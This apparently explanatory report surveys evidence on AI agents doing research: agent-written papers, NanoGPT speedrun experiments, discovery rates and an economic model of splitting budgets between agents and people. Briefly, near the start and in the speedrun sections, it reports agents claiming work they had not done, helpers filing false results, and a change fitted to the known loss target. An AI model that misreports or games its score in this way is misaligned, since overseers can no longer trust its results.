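*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a larger test in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and scientific machine learning. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished directions for follow-up work and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and no paper met all the conditions. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

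The grading in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) was strict. An AI judge assessed every paper four times, and a paper that failed a single criterion failed the integrity check. Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in their agents' final papers, because the main agent had caught five false reports from its helpers. Misreporting may therefore depend heavily on how people set up the agents. Where it is common, somebody has to check every result against the records, so delegating the research saves much less human time.

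### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

In an earlier study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, reviewers who did not know where ideas came from rated AI-generated ideas higher than those of human experts for novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system produced 4,000 seed ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

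Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested how such ideas turned out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a human or AI idea on a topic the researcher preferred. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea, without changing its core method, and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

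| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower average scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas when they saw only the proposals.

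The experiment also shows how much work it takes to find out whether research ideas are good. Testing 43 ideas, all chosen to be feasible within three months, took more than 4,400 hours of skilled work. On most measures, the ideas' scores before execution were only weakly correlated with their scores afterwards. A laboratory that chose among thousands of AI proposals based on first impressions would probably often choose badly.

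Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the AI ideas, so the size of the drop may not apply to current models. Kanke's newer study, which also carried out the ideas, had six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, propose 415 small experiments. Separate agents ran them, and AI judges then rated 194, a respectable share, as sound, valuable and new. However, no people proposed experiments for comparison or checked the judges' ratings.

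### What agents pursue when they can choose

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the kinds of ideas that people and models develop from the same earlier works. They took 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works that each paper seemed to build on. Nine models then proposed a new idea from the titles and abstracts of those works.

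Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate literatures, methods or kinds of evidence, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23–39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones. People more often set out to explain a result, measure something or expose a failure. Part of the difference may arise because the human ideas had survived months of work and peer review, while the models answered a single request. The models were also asked to find gaps across several abstracts, which may have encouraged them to connect the abstracts.

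Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found a similar pattern with agents that could search for more literature and were told to be original. They analysed 219,655 ideas across 12 scientific fields, using a language model to represent each text as a point in space, with similar ideas close together. Within a research area, AI ideas were on average 0.554 apart, compared with 0.599 for human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the papers they started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers citing the same work.

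Using several different models increased the variety of ideas only a little. Ideas from different models in the same area were 0.570 apart on average, still closer together than human papers were. A laboratory running thousands of agents may therefore explore far fewer directions than it has agents.

Kanke's study is the closest to frontier AI R&D. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. Each model was told to propose novel research inspired by the paper and chose its own questions. According to AI reviewers, 66% of the experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all listed the same check first, both alone and as teams.

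These figures come closer than the other studies to measuring the share of work that is frontier research, though they count proposals rather than effort. The share is 5% if only new directions count as frontier work, and about 31% if the definition includes every experiment that went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would think of. Both figures describe 45-minute experiments on one GPU, and the agents might choose differently with more time or compute.

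The agents also ranked their five proposals from most to least worth pursuing. They tended to write the obvious experiments first, then rank them in roughly the order they had written them. Their first choice matched the one AI auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the first experiment written did about as well. When models ranked experiments without seeing the proposing agent's reasoning, they put an unusual one first less often than random picking would have. If a laboratory used such rankings to choose which experiments to run, the work could become more routine than the proposals.

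### How PrimeScientist divides its effort

In *PRIMESCIENTIST*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that divides a research budget among competing plans. One AI agent writes the plans and another carries them out. The system stores the plans as a tree, in which each branch starts with a plan and continues with variations of it. At each step the system moves down the tree, choosing branches at random but favouring those with better results. If it reaches an untested plan, it runs the experiment. If the plan has already been tested, the planning agent studies the result and proposes up to three variations.

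The system favors successful branches more strongly as its budget runs out. It chooses a tested branch with a probability proportional to *Q*^(1/*r*), where *Q* is the average score of the branch's tested plans and *r* is the fraction of the budget left. The exponent cannot exceed 10. For an untested plan, the system estimates the value from the parent's value and the planning agent's expectations.

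Suppose two tested branches have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the whole budget left, the power is 1 and the system chooses the better branch 67% of the time. With half left, the power is 2 and it chooses the better branch 80% of the time. With a tenth left, it does so over 99.9% of the time. The system therefore explores more early on, when it can still use what it learns, and concentrates on its best plan as the budget runs out.

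Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, a simpler loop that keeps changing one line of work and undoes any change that doesn't help. Both had 1.5 million tokens per task. On 12 tasks of rediscovering known findings about AI, PrimeScientist scored 0.774 on average with 13 attempts, while AutoResearch scored 0.702 with 27. One task accounts for much of the difference, and without it the scores are 0.753 and 0.727. Each system made only one search per task, so luck could have affected the result.

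PrimeScientist's saving in attempts is better established than its improvement in quality. Using a smaller model, the team ran three searches for each of six programming tasks. The two systems' average scores were nearly identical, but PrimeScientist needed 24% fewer attempts. In a separate test on six tasks, the team changed only the rule for choosing branches. The average score was 0.537 with PrimeScientist's rule and 0.502 with random choice, so much of the benefit may come from keeping alternative plans available.

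PrimeScientist chose how to investigate a question but not which question, and the findings it looked for were already known. Its rules could also work against ideas that need scale. It stops pursuing a plan that scores more than 0.05 below the current value of the branch the plan came from, so it would probably drop an architecture that does badly at 100 million parameters but well at 10 billion. Yu and colleagues' budget also counts tokens, not GPU hours, so an expensive training run uses no more of the budget than a quick test if the agents read and write the same amount of text.

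### Are these weaknesses temporary?

Better models may overcome many of these problems, and some evidence from 2026 supports this. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, Claude Opus 5.0 used experiment compute about nine times as efficiently as Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models also keep improving their solutions for longer. After 30 of the 40 chip hours, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Submissions that changed the structure of a borrowed method were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

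Current models also differ in how closely they stick to what they have read. In Kanke's study, about 60% of the experiments from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way, compared with about 13% of those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The difference held for all seven papers. These are all leading models from the same period, so a preference for obvious experiments is probably avoidable in language models, and developers may be able to train it away. However, unusual experiments were not always the most promising, and the AI reviewers recommended larger studies more often for the Claude models' proposals.

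Other results suggest that some weaknesses will last longer. Hiding the score reduced the efficiency of Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5 by a similar proportion, so there is no clear sign that newer models depend less on having a score. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the quality of the final solutions, relative to the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, even though models were reaching good solutions much sooner. They suggest that progress so far has come from tuning and moderately difficult adaptation, and may slow if further gains require new ideas.

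Greater general ability did not bring a broader range of ideas in Tang and Yang's comparison, where GPT-5.4 fell further short of human breadth than any of the four smaller open models. Extra organisation has helped only modestly. Kanke's teams of agents cost more than single agents but did not clearly propose better experiments. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software around their agents. It made broad changes based on a single result, much as the agents had done.

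Skill at designing and running experiments will probably keep improving quickly, because developers can measure it and train for it. There is much less evidence about skill at choosing research questions, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not test and Kanke tested only on a small scale. Better models will remove only part of the work of verifying results. A better researcher can predict more results, but if a method works only in very large models, someone still has to train one to be sure.

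Kanke proposes a follow-up that would test the choice more directly. Agents would receive a fixed research budget to divide among their own experiments and could revise the plan after the first results. Human researchers would receive the same budget. The experiment could measure how much effort agents devote to frontier work when nobody assigns the task, and whether people would spend the money differently.

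## What do agents find when told to improve an algorithm?

Making an algorithm faster suits agents because every change gets a score. Agents have found real improvements this way, including some in the training of leading models, but those improvements could come from new methods or from applying known ones. Because people set the goal, the tests mainly show how far agents' abilities extend. They provide evidence about the share of effort that goes to frontier work only where somebody recorded what the agents tried, and even then they only show how agents spend their effort when the score is all that counts.

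### Two years of the NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants start from a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and train it on a fixed collection of web text using eight H100 chips. They can change the architecture, the training method and the code, but the model must reach a validation loss of 3.28 or lower. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on.

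The starting version in the NanoGPT speedrun took about 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had cut this to three minutes by January 2025, made little progress until July, then cut the time by another 20% within three months. By April 2026 they had set 82 records, and the time was under a minute and a half.

METR sorted the first 77 records, which cover a 31-fold speed-up, with help from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It rated how obvious each idea was and where it came from. The origins were as follows:

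| Origin | Meaning | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | A technique taken directly from a paper or library | Switching to a faster attention library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | Skip connections borrowed from image models | 3.0 times |
| Invented | The core idea began in the speedrun | The Muon optimiser | 1.6 times |

The three factors multiply to give roughly the whole speed-up. If equal percentage gains count as equal progress, imported methods account for about 55% of it and inventions for about 14%. Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate together produced a 21-fold speed-up, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for deeper ideas. People also made most of their progress here by applying what others had already found.

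The third record came from Muon, the only invention among the first 20 records. Muon is an optimiser, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training text. It evens out each adjustment so that a few strong directions do not dominate, and it cut the training time by about 21%. Developers later used it for the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so it is far more valuable to AI R&D than to the speedrun. A trick that works only on a tiny model could also set a record but be useless elsewhere.

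Contestants invented more as they used up the published methods. A third of the records after the first 20 were inventions, including a new form of attention in record 58. These later gains were much smaller than Muon's, so an agent's discovery in 2026 is better compared with human discoveries from the same time.

By April 2026 the official history credited four records to AI agents, each with a human co-contributor. All four came from research systems built by specialist teams. One agent fused several steps of a calculation into a single kernel, and another improved how a kernel reads memory. A third, Station, did useful but ordinary debugging when it discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

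METR classified none of the four as an invention or a deep idea. However, about a third of the later records were inventions, and at that rate a group of four would include none about 20% of the time. The history also leaves out failed attempts, how much computing power each agent used, and how much the human partner directed it.

### What an agent can find for $10,000

In July 2026 METR addressed some of these gaps by running agents on the speedrun itself and counting what they spent. It introduced the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers improve an algorithm by the same amount. Above that budget, humans improve it more cheaply.

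METR first estimated how much people spend to make training 1% faster. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 records between them and asked about six of those records in detail. The six had taken about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. An AI judge that read the code changes behind the records estimated ten hours per 1%. The judge had underestimated the six known cases, so METR multiplied the judge's estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

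Most of the human hours went into ideas that failed. The inventor of the attention method in record 58 spent about three days of a Christmas holiday trying some 30 ideas. Most failed, but the attention method made training 3.1% faster. METR had expected each 1% speedup to take more work than the last, but the work needed stayed roughly level while the record time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

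METR is unsure of the $2,500 figure, partly because it leaves out research that contestants borrowed from papers. The figure also leaves out their computing costs, which were small. The two people interviewed had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records.

METR started each agent's run from record 78, set in March 2026 at 85.56 seconds. It had first tried starting from record 12, but Claude Opus 4.7 remembered later records and said it would apply "known speedrun improvements". None of the models METR questioned knew of any record after the 78th. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on model use and GPU time over five days, and had 32 H100s available throughout. Agents often declared themselves finished early, so the software prompted them to continue.

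Training times and losses vary by chance, so METR did more than 40 reruns of every solution reported as an improvement. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, but Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster.

METR counted six models, but its written results name only these four and GPT-5.2. The Decoder also reported six models and named the same five. METR's results fit a count of six, since two models had a horizon of zero and four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

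Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. The horizon is the budget above which a laboratory would get more from paying a person than from running the agent. The agents found most of their gains early and then slowed down. METR estimates that a person could match the full 1.5% gain for about $3,750, well below the $10,000 limit on the agent's run.

The agents were wasteful with experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A less wasteful set-up would make their gains cheaper but would probably not change the horizon much. If an agent stalls at a gain of 1.3%, a person who spends more than about $3,300 will do better, even if the agent's gain cost almost nothing.

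The horizon depends much more on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 figure is larger than the budget for a run, so it was presumably extrapolated from the agent's curve. The dollar values are too uncertain to plan a research budget around. The more reliable finding is that spending up to $10,000 on the agent produced the equivalent of one or two human contributions, in a contest that had used about $250,000 of human labour.

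### Mostly knobs

METR listed ten main changes by the two best agents and asked the speedrun's maintainer to review them. The maintainer would accept about 70% of them, but thought the agents mostly explored ideas of low novelty and described the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The changes the maintainer would accept provided about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%.

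The maintainer's favourite change came from GPT-5.5. The agent timed the steps of training in its own logs, saw that preparing the data was causing delays, and rewrote the data-loading code, for a gain of about 0.4%. Most of Opus 4.8's gain came from shortening the training schedule and giving a larger share of it to the last stage, in which the model trains on longer stretches of text. Both changes are good engineering, but neither is a new training method.

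The maintainer rejected changes that worked only because the target was known in advance. For example, one change by GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target. This saves time at the end of a contest run but would be of little use to anyone training a different model. Freezing part of a network late in training is a reasonable technique in general, but the agent had fitted it too closely to this target.

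GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. This suggests that almost none of its attempts were frontier work. People also make fewer large changes at this stage of the contest, because the big savings are gone, but METR found that human contributions more often involved architecture or system changes that could help other models.

METR's experiment tested agents working alone, not researchers using agents to tune their ideas. A researcher and an agent together might do better than either could separately.

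### Newer models and a larger budget

The Decoder noted that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds tools for autonomous research, tested them in August 2026 on a different version of the speedrun. In this *optimiser track*, contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings, not the architecture or data. Whoever reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps wins, however long each step takes.

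The company had already run Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on this track for two weeks in the spring. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the two agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 chip hours. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, when the human record was 2,990. Its winning recipe relied heavily on methods that human contestants had published during the contest, including a variant of Muon that the agent found only because its developers had to restart it.

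To test invention directly, one stage of the project required every idea to pass a novelty check before the agents could pursue it, which ruled out recombining ideas from the public leaderboard and known papers. The agents generated plenty of ideas, but none improved on the baseline. The same two models set new records in every session when they were free to borrow. People intervened about 100 times across the project, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken a rule or fixated on one method.

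In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the August experiment, 18 models made 153 runs with no internet access. Each run had eight H200 chips, and the longest lasted more than a week. The agents began with a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and they knew that a better one existed. The best human claim stood at 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists how much of that gap each model closed, including these six:

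| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 clearly beat both of the models METR had found most capable. Even so, Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. All the winning techniques resembled published ones, and almost every model found the same ideas.

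The models differed in how well they tested those ideas. Weaker ones abandoned a whole family of methods after one bad run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea was wrong. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. One late retest saved 31 steps. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. This kind of research taste can bring large gains even when a model invents nothing new.

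These results are not comparable with METR's percentages, because METR's agents had to improve on the best recipe people had, while Prime Intellect's were mostly catching up with one. The newer models may also have seen some of the winning methods in training. Luck also affects the results. Two runs of the same model typically finished 54 steps apart after 24 hours, or 8% of the gap, and Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising.

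GPT-5.5 took part in both of Prime Intellect's experiments. It reached 2,950 steps in the spring, when it could read other contestants' work, and 3,234 in August, when it could not. The spring project also lasted much longer, so the difference is only weak evidence of how much the agent's result depended on human ideas. In a few trial runs, Prime Intellect found that models were slightly more creative without access to papers.

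Agents did worse on other tests. Intology, which built one of the agents credited with a speedrun record, created *NanoGPT-Bench* to measure how much human progress agents could recover. Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch recovered 9.3%, in runs that lasted about 2.7 days each, according to Prime Intellect. They spent most of their compute on tuning settings and rarely attempted algorithmic research. Claude Code and Autoresearch considered changes to the algorithm more often than Codex, but tended to avoid implementing them. These results come close to measuring the frontier share of experiment compute. Since tuning used most of the compute, that share was below half even if all the rest went to something new.

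Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the largest gain by an agent system on the original speedrun, cutting the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or 2.8%. The system runs many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones and checks whether the results are due to cheating or chance. At METR's rate, the same gain would cost a person about $7,000, but comparing the system with a person would also require knowing how much Recursive's search cost.

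### From autoresearch to Gemini

Many of these systems build on a simple program called autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and keeps the change if the loss falls. Karpathy reported that an early run tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together gave an 11% improvement. Because each trial takes only five minutes, an agent can make progress even when about 97% of its changes fail. Such short trials favour tuning over methods that help only at scale.

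Recursive's system went further on the same task. Its model trained to the quality of Karpathy's overnight result roughly 1.3 times as fast as the best solution from a public project involving dozens of people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive attributes the gain to a combination of changes to the architecture, optimiser, attention and other parts. One of the biggest was a richer form of short-context memory, a mechanism the starting model already had in a simpler form. This change would probably count as Modified rather than Invented in Jaffe and Sherburn's terms.

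Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, was an early case of AI speeding up the training of a leading model. It uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the best. According to METR, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This made an important kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%, implying that the kernel took up only about 5% of that time. Although the work benefited a frontier model, it was closer to tuning than to inventing a new method, because dividing matrices into blocks is a standard approach.

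OpenAI has described a similar case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a *speculator*, a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check. This work raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%. Speculators were already an established technique, so this too was mainly a successful application of known methods.

Anthropic reports much larger gains when it has its own models speed up the code that trains a small language model. The typical speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. Prime Intellect notes that the task runs on CPUs rather than GPUs. A 52-fold gain is possible only if the starting code is very slow, and the speedrun's first 31-fold gain came mostly from imported and adapted methods. Anthropic's figure shows that its models have become much better at optimising code that nobody has optimised before. Laboratories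 have already spent years optimising their main training code, so the 1–1.5% in METR's test is probably a better guide to what those agents could add there on their own.

### Is discovery speeding up overall?

If agents were making many important discoveries, the total rate of discoveries should rise, whether or not anyone credited AI. In August 2026 METR looked for such a rise in public data from computer security, mathematics and optimisation, using January 2026 as a possible turning point. Agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some errors probably remain.

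The clearest rise was in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit:

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

Records link most of the additional flaws found in cURL and OpenSSL to AI. The cause is less clear for Firefox and Microsoft, where only 11% and 1.3% of the 2026 entries show any sign of AI. The count also overstates the importance of the change. Of the 15 AI-linked flaws in cURL, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly than the number reported.

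METR thinks progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, though this is harder to measure. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Researchers also solved three problems from well-known lists with the help of AI in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which a mathematician and Claude Fable found a counterexample. METR considers these solutions weak evidence because the lists are short and researchers solve few of the problems on them in any year.

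METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven optimisation series it examined. Five NanoGPT speedrun records had been credited to AI by then, but they made up a fairly small share of its progress. In a contest to train an image classifier, an agent cut the record by about 23%, but people had made gains of that size before. One change credited to a language model made the chess program Stockfish 0.6% faster. The lack of clear acceleration puzzled METR because in January a team had reported using AI to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried, for very little money.

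The supply of easy targets may explain the difference. There is an enormous amount of software, and every flaw adds one to the count, even if an agent found it by applying a known technique to code nobody had examined closely. A new optimisation record has to beat everything that people have already tried. Agents that mostly do routine work could therefore multiply the number of known vulnerabilities while hardly moving the record for training a small language model. The difficulty of verification cannot explain the difference, because it is easy to check whether a chess program has become stronger or a training run shorter, and these series still did not speed up.

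METR suggests other explanations, including how much people spend. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and nobody has announced anything similar for the speedrun.

Secrecy could also hide an acceleration in AI R&D. A security flaw usually becomes public once it is fixed, but a laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason to keep the method secret. METR counted only public discoveries and thinks it plausible that laboratories are making more algorithmic discoveries than they disclose. Anthropic also limits how much Fable 5 helps outside users develop frontier language models, so public contests may understate what the company's own researchers can get from its models.

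## How would a laboratory split its budget between agents and people?

On the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found most of their gains early and then slowed down, while people kept finding improvements at a fairly steady cost. A laboratory that can pay for either has to decide how much to spend on agents before returning to people. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models this decision as a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. The robot works cheaply but reaches only the lower branches.

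The model gives the agents' share of a research budget, which is different from the share spent on frontier work. A "low apple" is any improvement the agent can find, whether or not the method is new, so agents could receive a quarter of the budget and spend all of it on frontier work, or none.

### Two searchers and one tree

Each apple represents a possible improvement to an algorithm and has a height between 0 and 1. People can find improvements at any height, but agents can find them only up to a height λ, called their reach. If the improvements are spread evenly by height, λ is also the fraction of them that agents can find. Neither people nor agents choose where to look within their range.

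Suppose a laboratory spends xₕ on people and xₐ on agents, who find improvements at rates rₕ and rₐ per unit of spending. The fraction still undiscovered is:

λe^(−rₕxₕ − rₐxₐ) + (1 − λ)e^(−rₕxₕ)

The first term covers the improvements that agents can make, and spending on either agents or people reduces it. The second term covers the remaining improvements, and only spending on people reduces it. If the laboratory pays only for agents, the second term stays at 1 − λ however much it spends.

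The tree holds a fixed stock of improvements, but algorithmic progress has no known limit. Cunningham and Shetty therefore let an algorithm's efficiency rise without limit as the fraction of improvements still undiscovered approaches zero. People can then keep raising efficiency indefinitely, as in the economist Charles Jones's standard model of research, while agents working alone stall at a level set by their reach.

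### When to stop paying the agents

The next dollar should go to whoever will find more with it. Differentiating the equation gives the marginal return on each kind of spending:

- Agents: λrₐe^(−rₕxₕ − rₐxₐ)
- People: rₕ[λe^(−rₕxₕ − rₐxₐ) + (1 − λ)e^(−rₕxₕ)]

Both expressions contain e^(−rₕxₕ), so it cancels when the two returns are equal. This leaves λ(rₐ − rₕ)e^(−rₐxₐ) = (1 − λ)rₕ. Solving for xₐ gives the most that the laboratory should spend on agents:

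threshold = (1/rₐ) × ln[λ(rₐ − rₕ) / ((1 − λ)rₕ)]

The formula does not include spending on people. A laboratory should spend its budget on agents up to the threshold and anything above it on people. Human work thins out the high and low branches equally, so it never makes agents the better buy again.

If the reach is 0.6, the human rate is 1 and the agent rate is 10, then six in ten improvements are within the agents' reach at the start, and agents find each of these ten times as fast per dollar as people do. Agents are therefore better value as long as more than one in ten of the remaining improvements is within their reach. That proportion falls as agents find the improvements they can reach, and the laboratory should switch to people when it drops to one in ten. If the proportion were below one in ten at the start, the laboratory should spend nothing on agents.

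With these values the threshold is ln(13.5)/10, or about 0.26. The table shows the split for three budgets, and what the laboratory would find if it spent each budget only on people or only on agents.

| Budget | Spent on agents | Agents' share | Found with the best split | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% | 52% | 18% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 26% | 79% | 63% | 60% |
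| 2 | 0.26 | 13% | 92% | 86% | 60% |

The laboratory allocates the first part of any budget to agents. The result depends only on how much goes to agents and how much to people, so the laboratory could still spend the money for people in January and the money for agents in June.

The agents find about 56% of all improvements with spending of 0.26. People would need to spend 0.81 to find as many, so the agents save the laboratory 0.55. In a review of ways to measure agents' ability, METR (2026) defines this saving as the largest gap between what an agent's result would cost with people and what the agent costs. The gap is largest at the point where the laboratory should switch.

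The expenditure horizon is a poor guide to when a laboratory should switch from agents to people. In the example it is about 0.92, which means that agents find more than people when both are given the same budget below that amount. But a laboratory that kept paying agents until 0.92 would spend three and a half times as much on them as it should. Between 0.26 and 0.92, agents have still found more in total, but people would find more with the next dollar. METR (2026) notes that the saving and the horizon become similar when agents make their gains very quickly and then stop.

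### Longer reach and lower cost

If the agents' reach rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.26 to 0.44. At a reach of 0.99, the threshold is 0.68, so people would still receive nearly a third of a budget of 1 even though agents could find 99% of the improvements. Budgets below the threshold go entirely to agents, but agents get all of the budget at every size only when there are no improvements that people alone can find.

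Making agents cheaper can reduce the share of the budget that a laboratory spends on them. If their rate doubles from 10 to 20 and their reach stays at 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.17, because they need less money to find what they can. The laboratory still gets more for its budget. A falling share of spending on agents could therefore mean that they have become more efficient.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares models on seven difficult benchmarks at different spending limits. It attributes newer models' gains at larger budgets mainly to greater reach and reliability, rather than to consistently better use of tokens. If research works the same way, new models should raise the agents' share of the budget.

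Reach also depends on the problem. Cunningham and Shetty think that pre-training has relatively few low apples, because verifying results takes a lot of resources. They expect more in elicitation, which means getting better results from an existing model through prompts and supporting software. If reach were 0.3 for pre-training and 0.9 for elicitation, agents would get 14% of a budget of 1 for pre-training and 44% for elicitation. These reach values are illustrative, because Cunningham and Shetty sketched the difference without measuring it.

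The same calculation applies if improvements differ in value. The model counts each one equally, but an invention like Muon is worth far more than a better setting for one small model. If agents can reach 60% of the improvements, but those make up only 30% of the total value, agents should again get 14% of a budget of 1.

### A burst with each new model

Suppose the laboratory has split a budget of 1 optimally between people and agents with a reach of 0.6, leaving about 21% of the improvements undiscovered. A new agent then becomes available with a reach of 0.9 and the same rate of 10. More than three quarters of the remaining improvements are within its reach, so the laboratory starts spending on agents again. Spending another 0.34 on them cuts the undiscovered fraction to about 5%, which would have cost 1.39 with people. After that, returns from the new agent are low enough that the laboratory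 should switch its spending back to people.

Cunningham and Shetty compare this pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the idea in biology that species change in short bursts between long stable periods. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who has described a similar pattern in AI's work on Paul Erdős's problems. AI had helped to solve about fifty of them, about six hundred remained, and Tao expected the next big advance in models to bring a few more solutions.

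After each burst, people find the same proportion of the remaining ideas per dollar as before, so the agents have improved the algorithm without making later human research any faster. Most other models of AI R&D predict a lasting acceleration, either because AI makes researchers more productive or because it replaces them with a growing number of artificial ones. These models usually describe the state of research with a single number, such as the stock of ideas. The apple-picking model tracks easy and hard ideas separately, so two routes to the same efficiency can leave agents with different amounts to do.

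Overall progress could still look smooth. Laboratories release models often and constantly update the software around them, so one burst may begin before the last has ended. AI also helps people with their own research, and human discoveries can create new work for agents, but the model leaves out both effects.

Spending at OpenAI has risen partly as predicted. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces a chart of daily spending on agents by OpenAI's median researcher. It was near zero in February 2026, reached about $150 in June, stayed roughly level into July and then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last increase came when staff gained early access to GPT-6 Astra. But the model also predicts that spending will fall once the new agents have found what they can, and the chart ends too soon to show whether it did. The chart also includes spending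 on agents that help researchers with their own work, which the model does not cover.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an even steeper increase, OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In the apple-picking model, spending on agents can grow that fast only when they have just become worth using. With an agent rate of 10, raising the reach from 0.101 to 0.25 multiplies the threshold by about 100, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.99 multiplies it by only 2.6. If the model is roughly right, OpenAI's figure is better evidence of how little it used agents at the start than of how far they can now reach.

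### Two agents are not worth two people

In the model, a second agent adds less than the first because it searches the same branches, even if one agent can beat a person who has $1,000 to spend. In the example, the first 0.26 of spending on agents yields 56% of the improvements, and another 0.26 adds 4 percentage points. The first 0.26 spent on people yields 23%, and another 0.26 adds 18 points.

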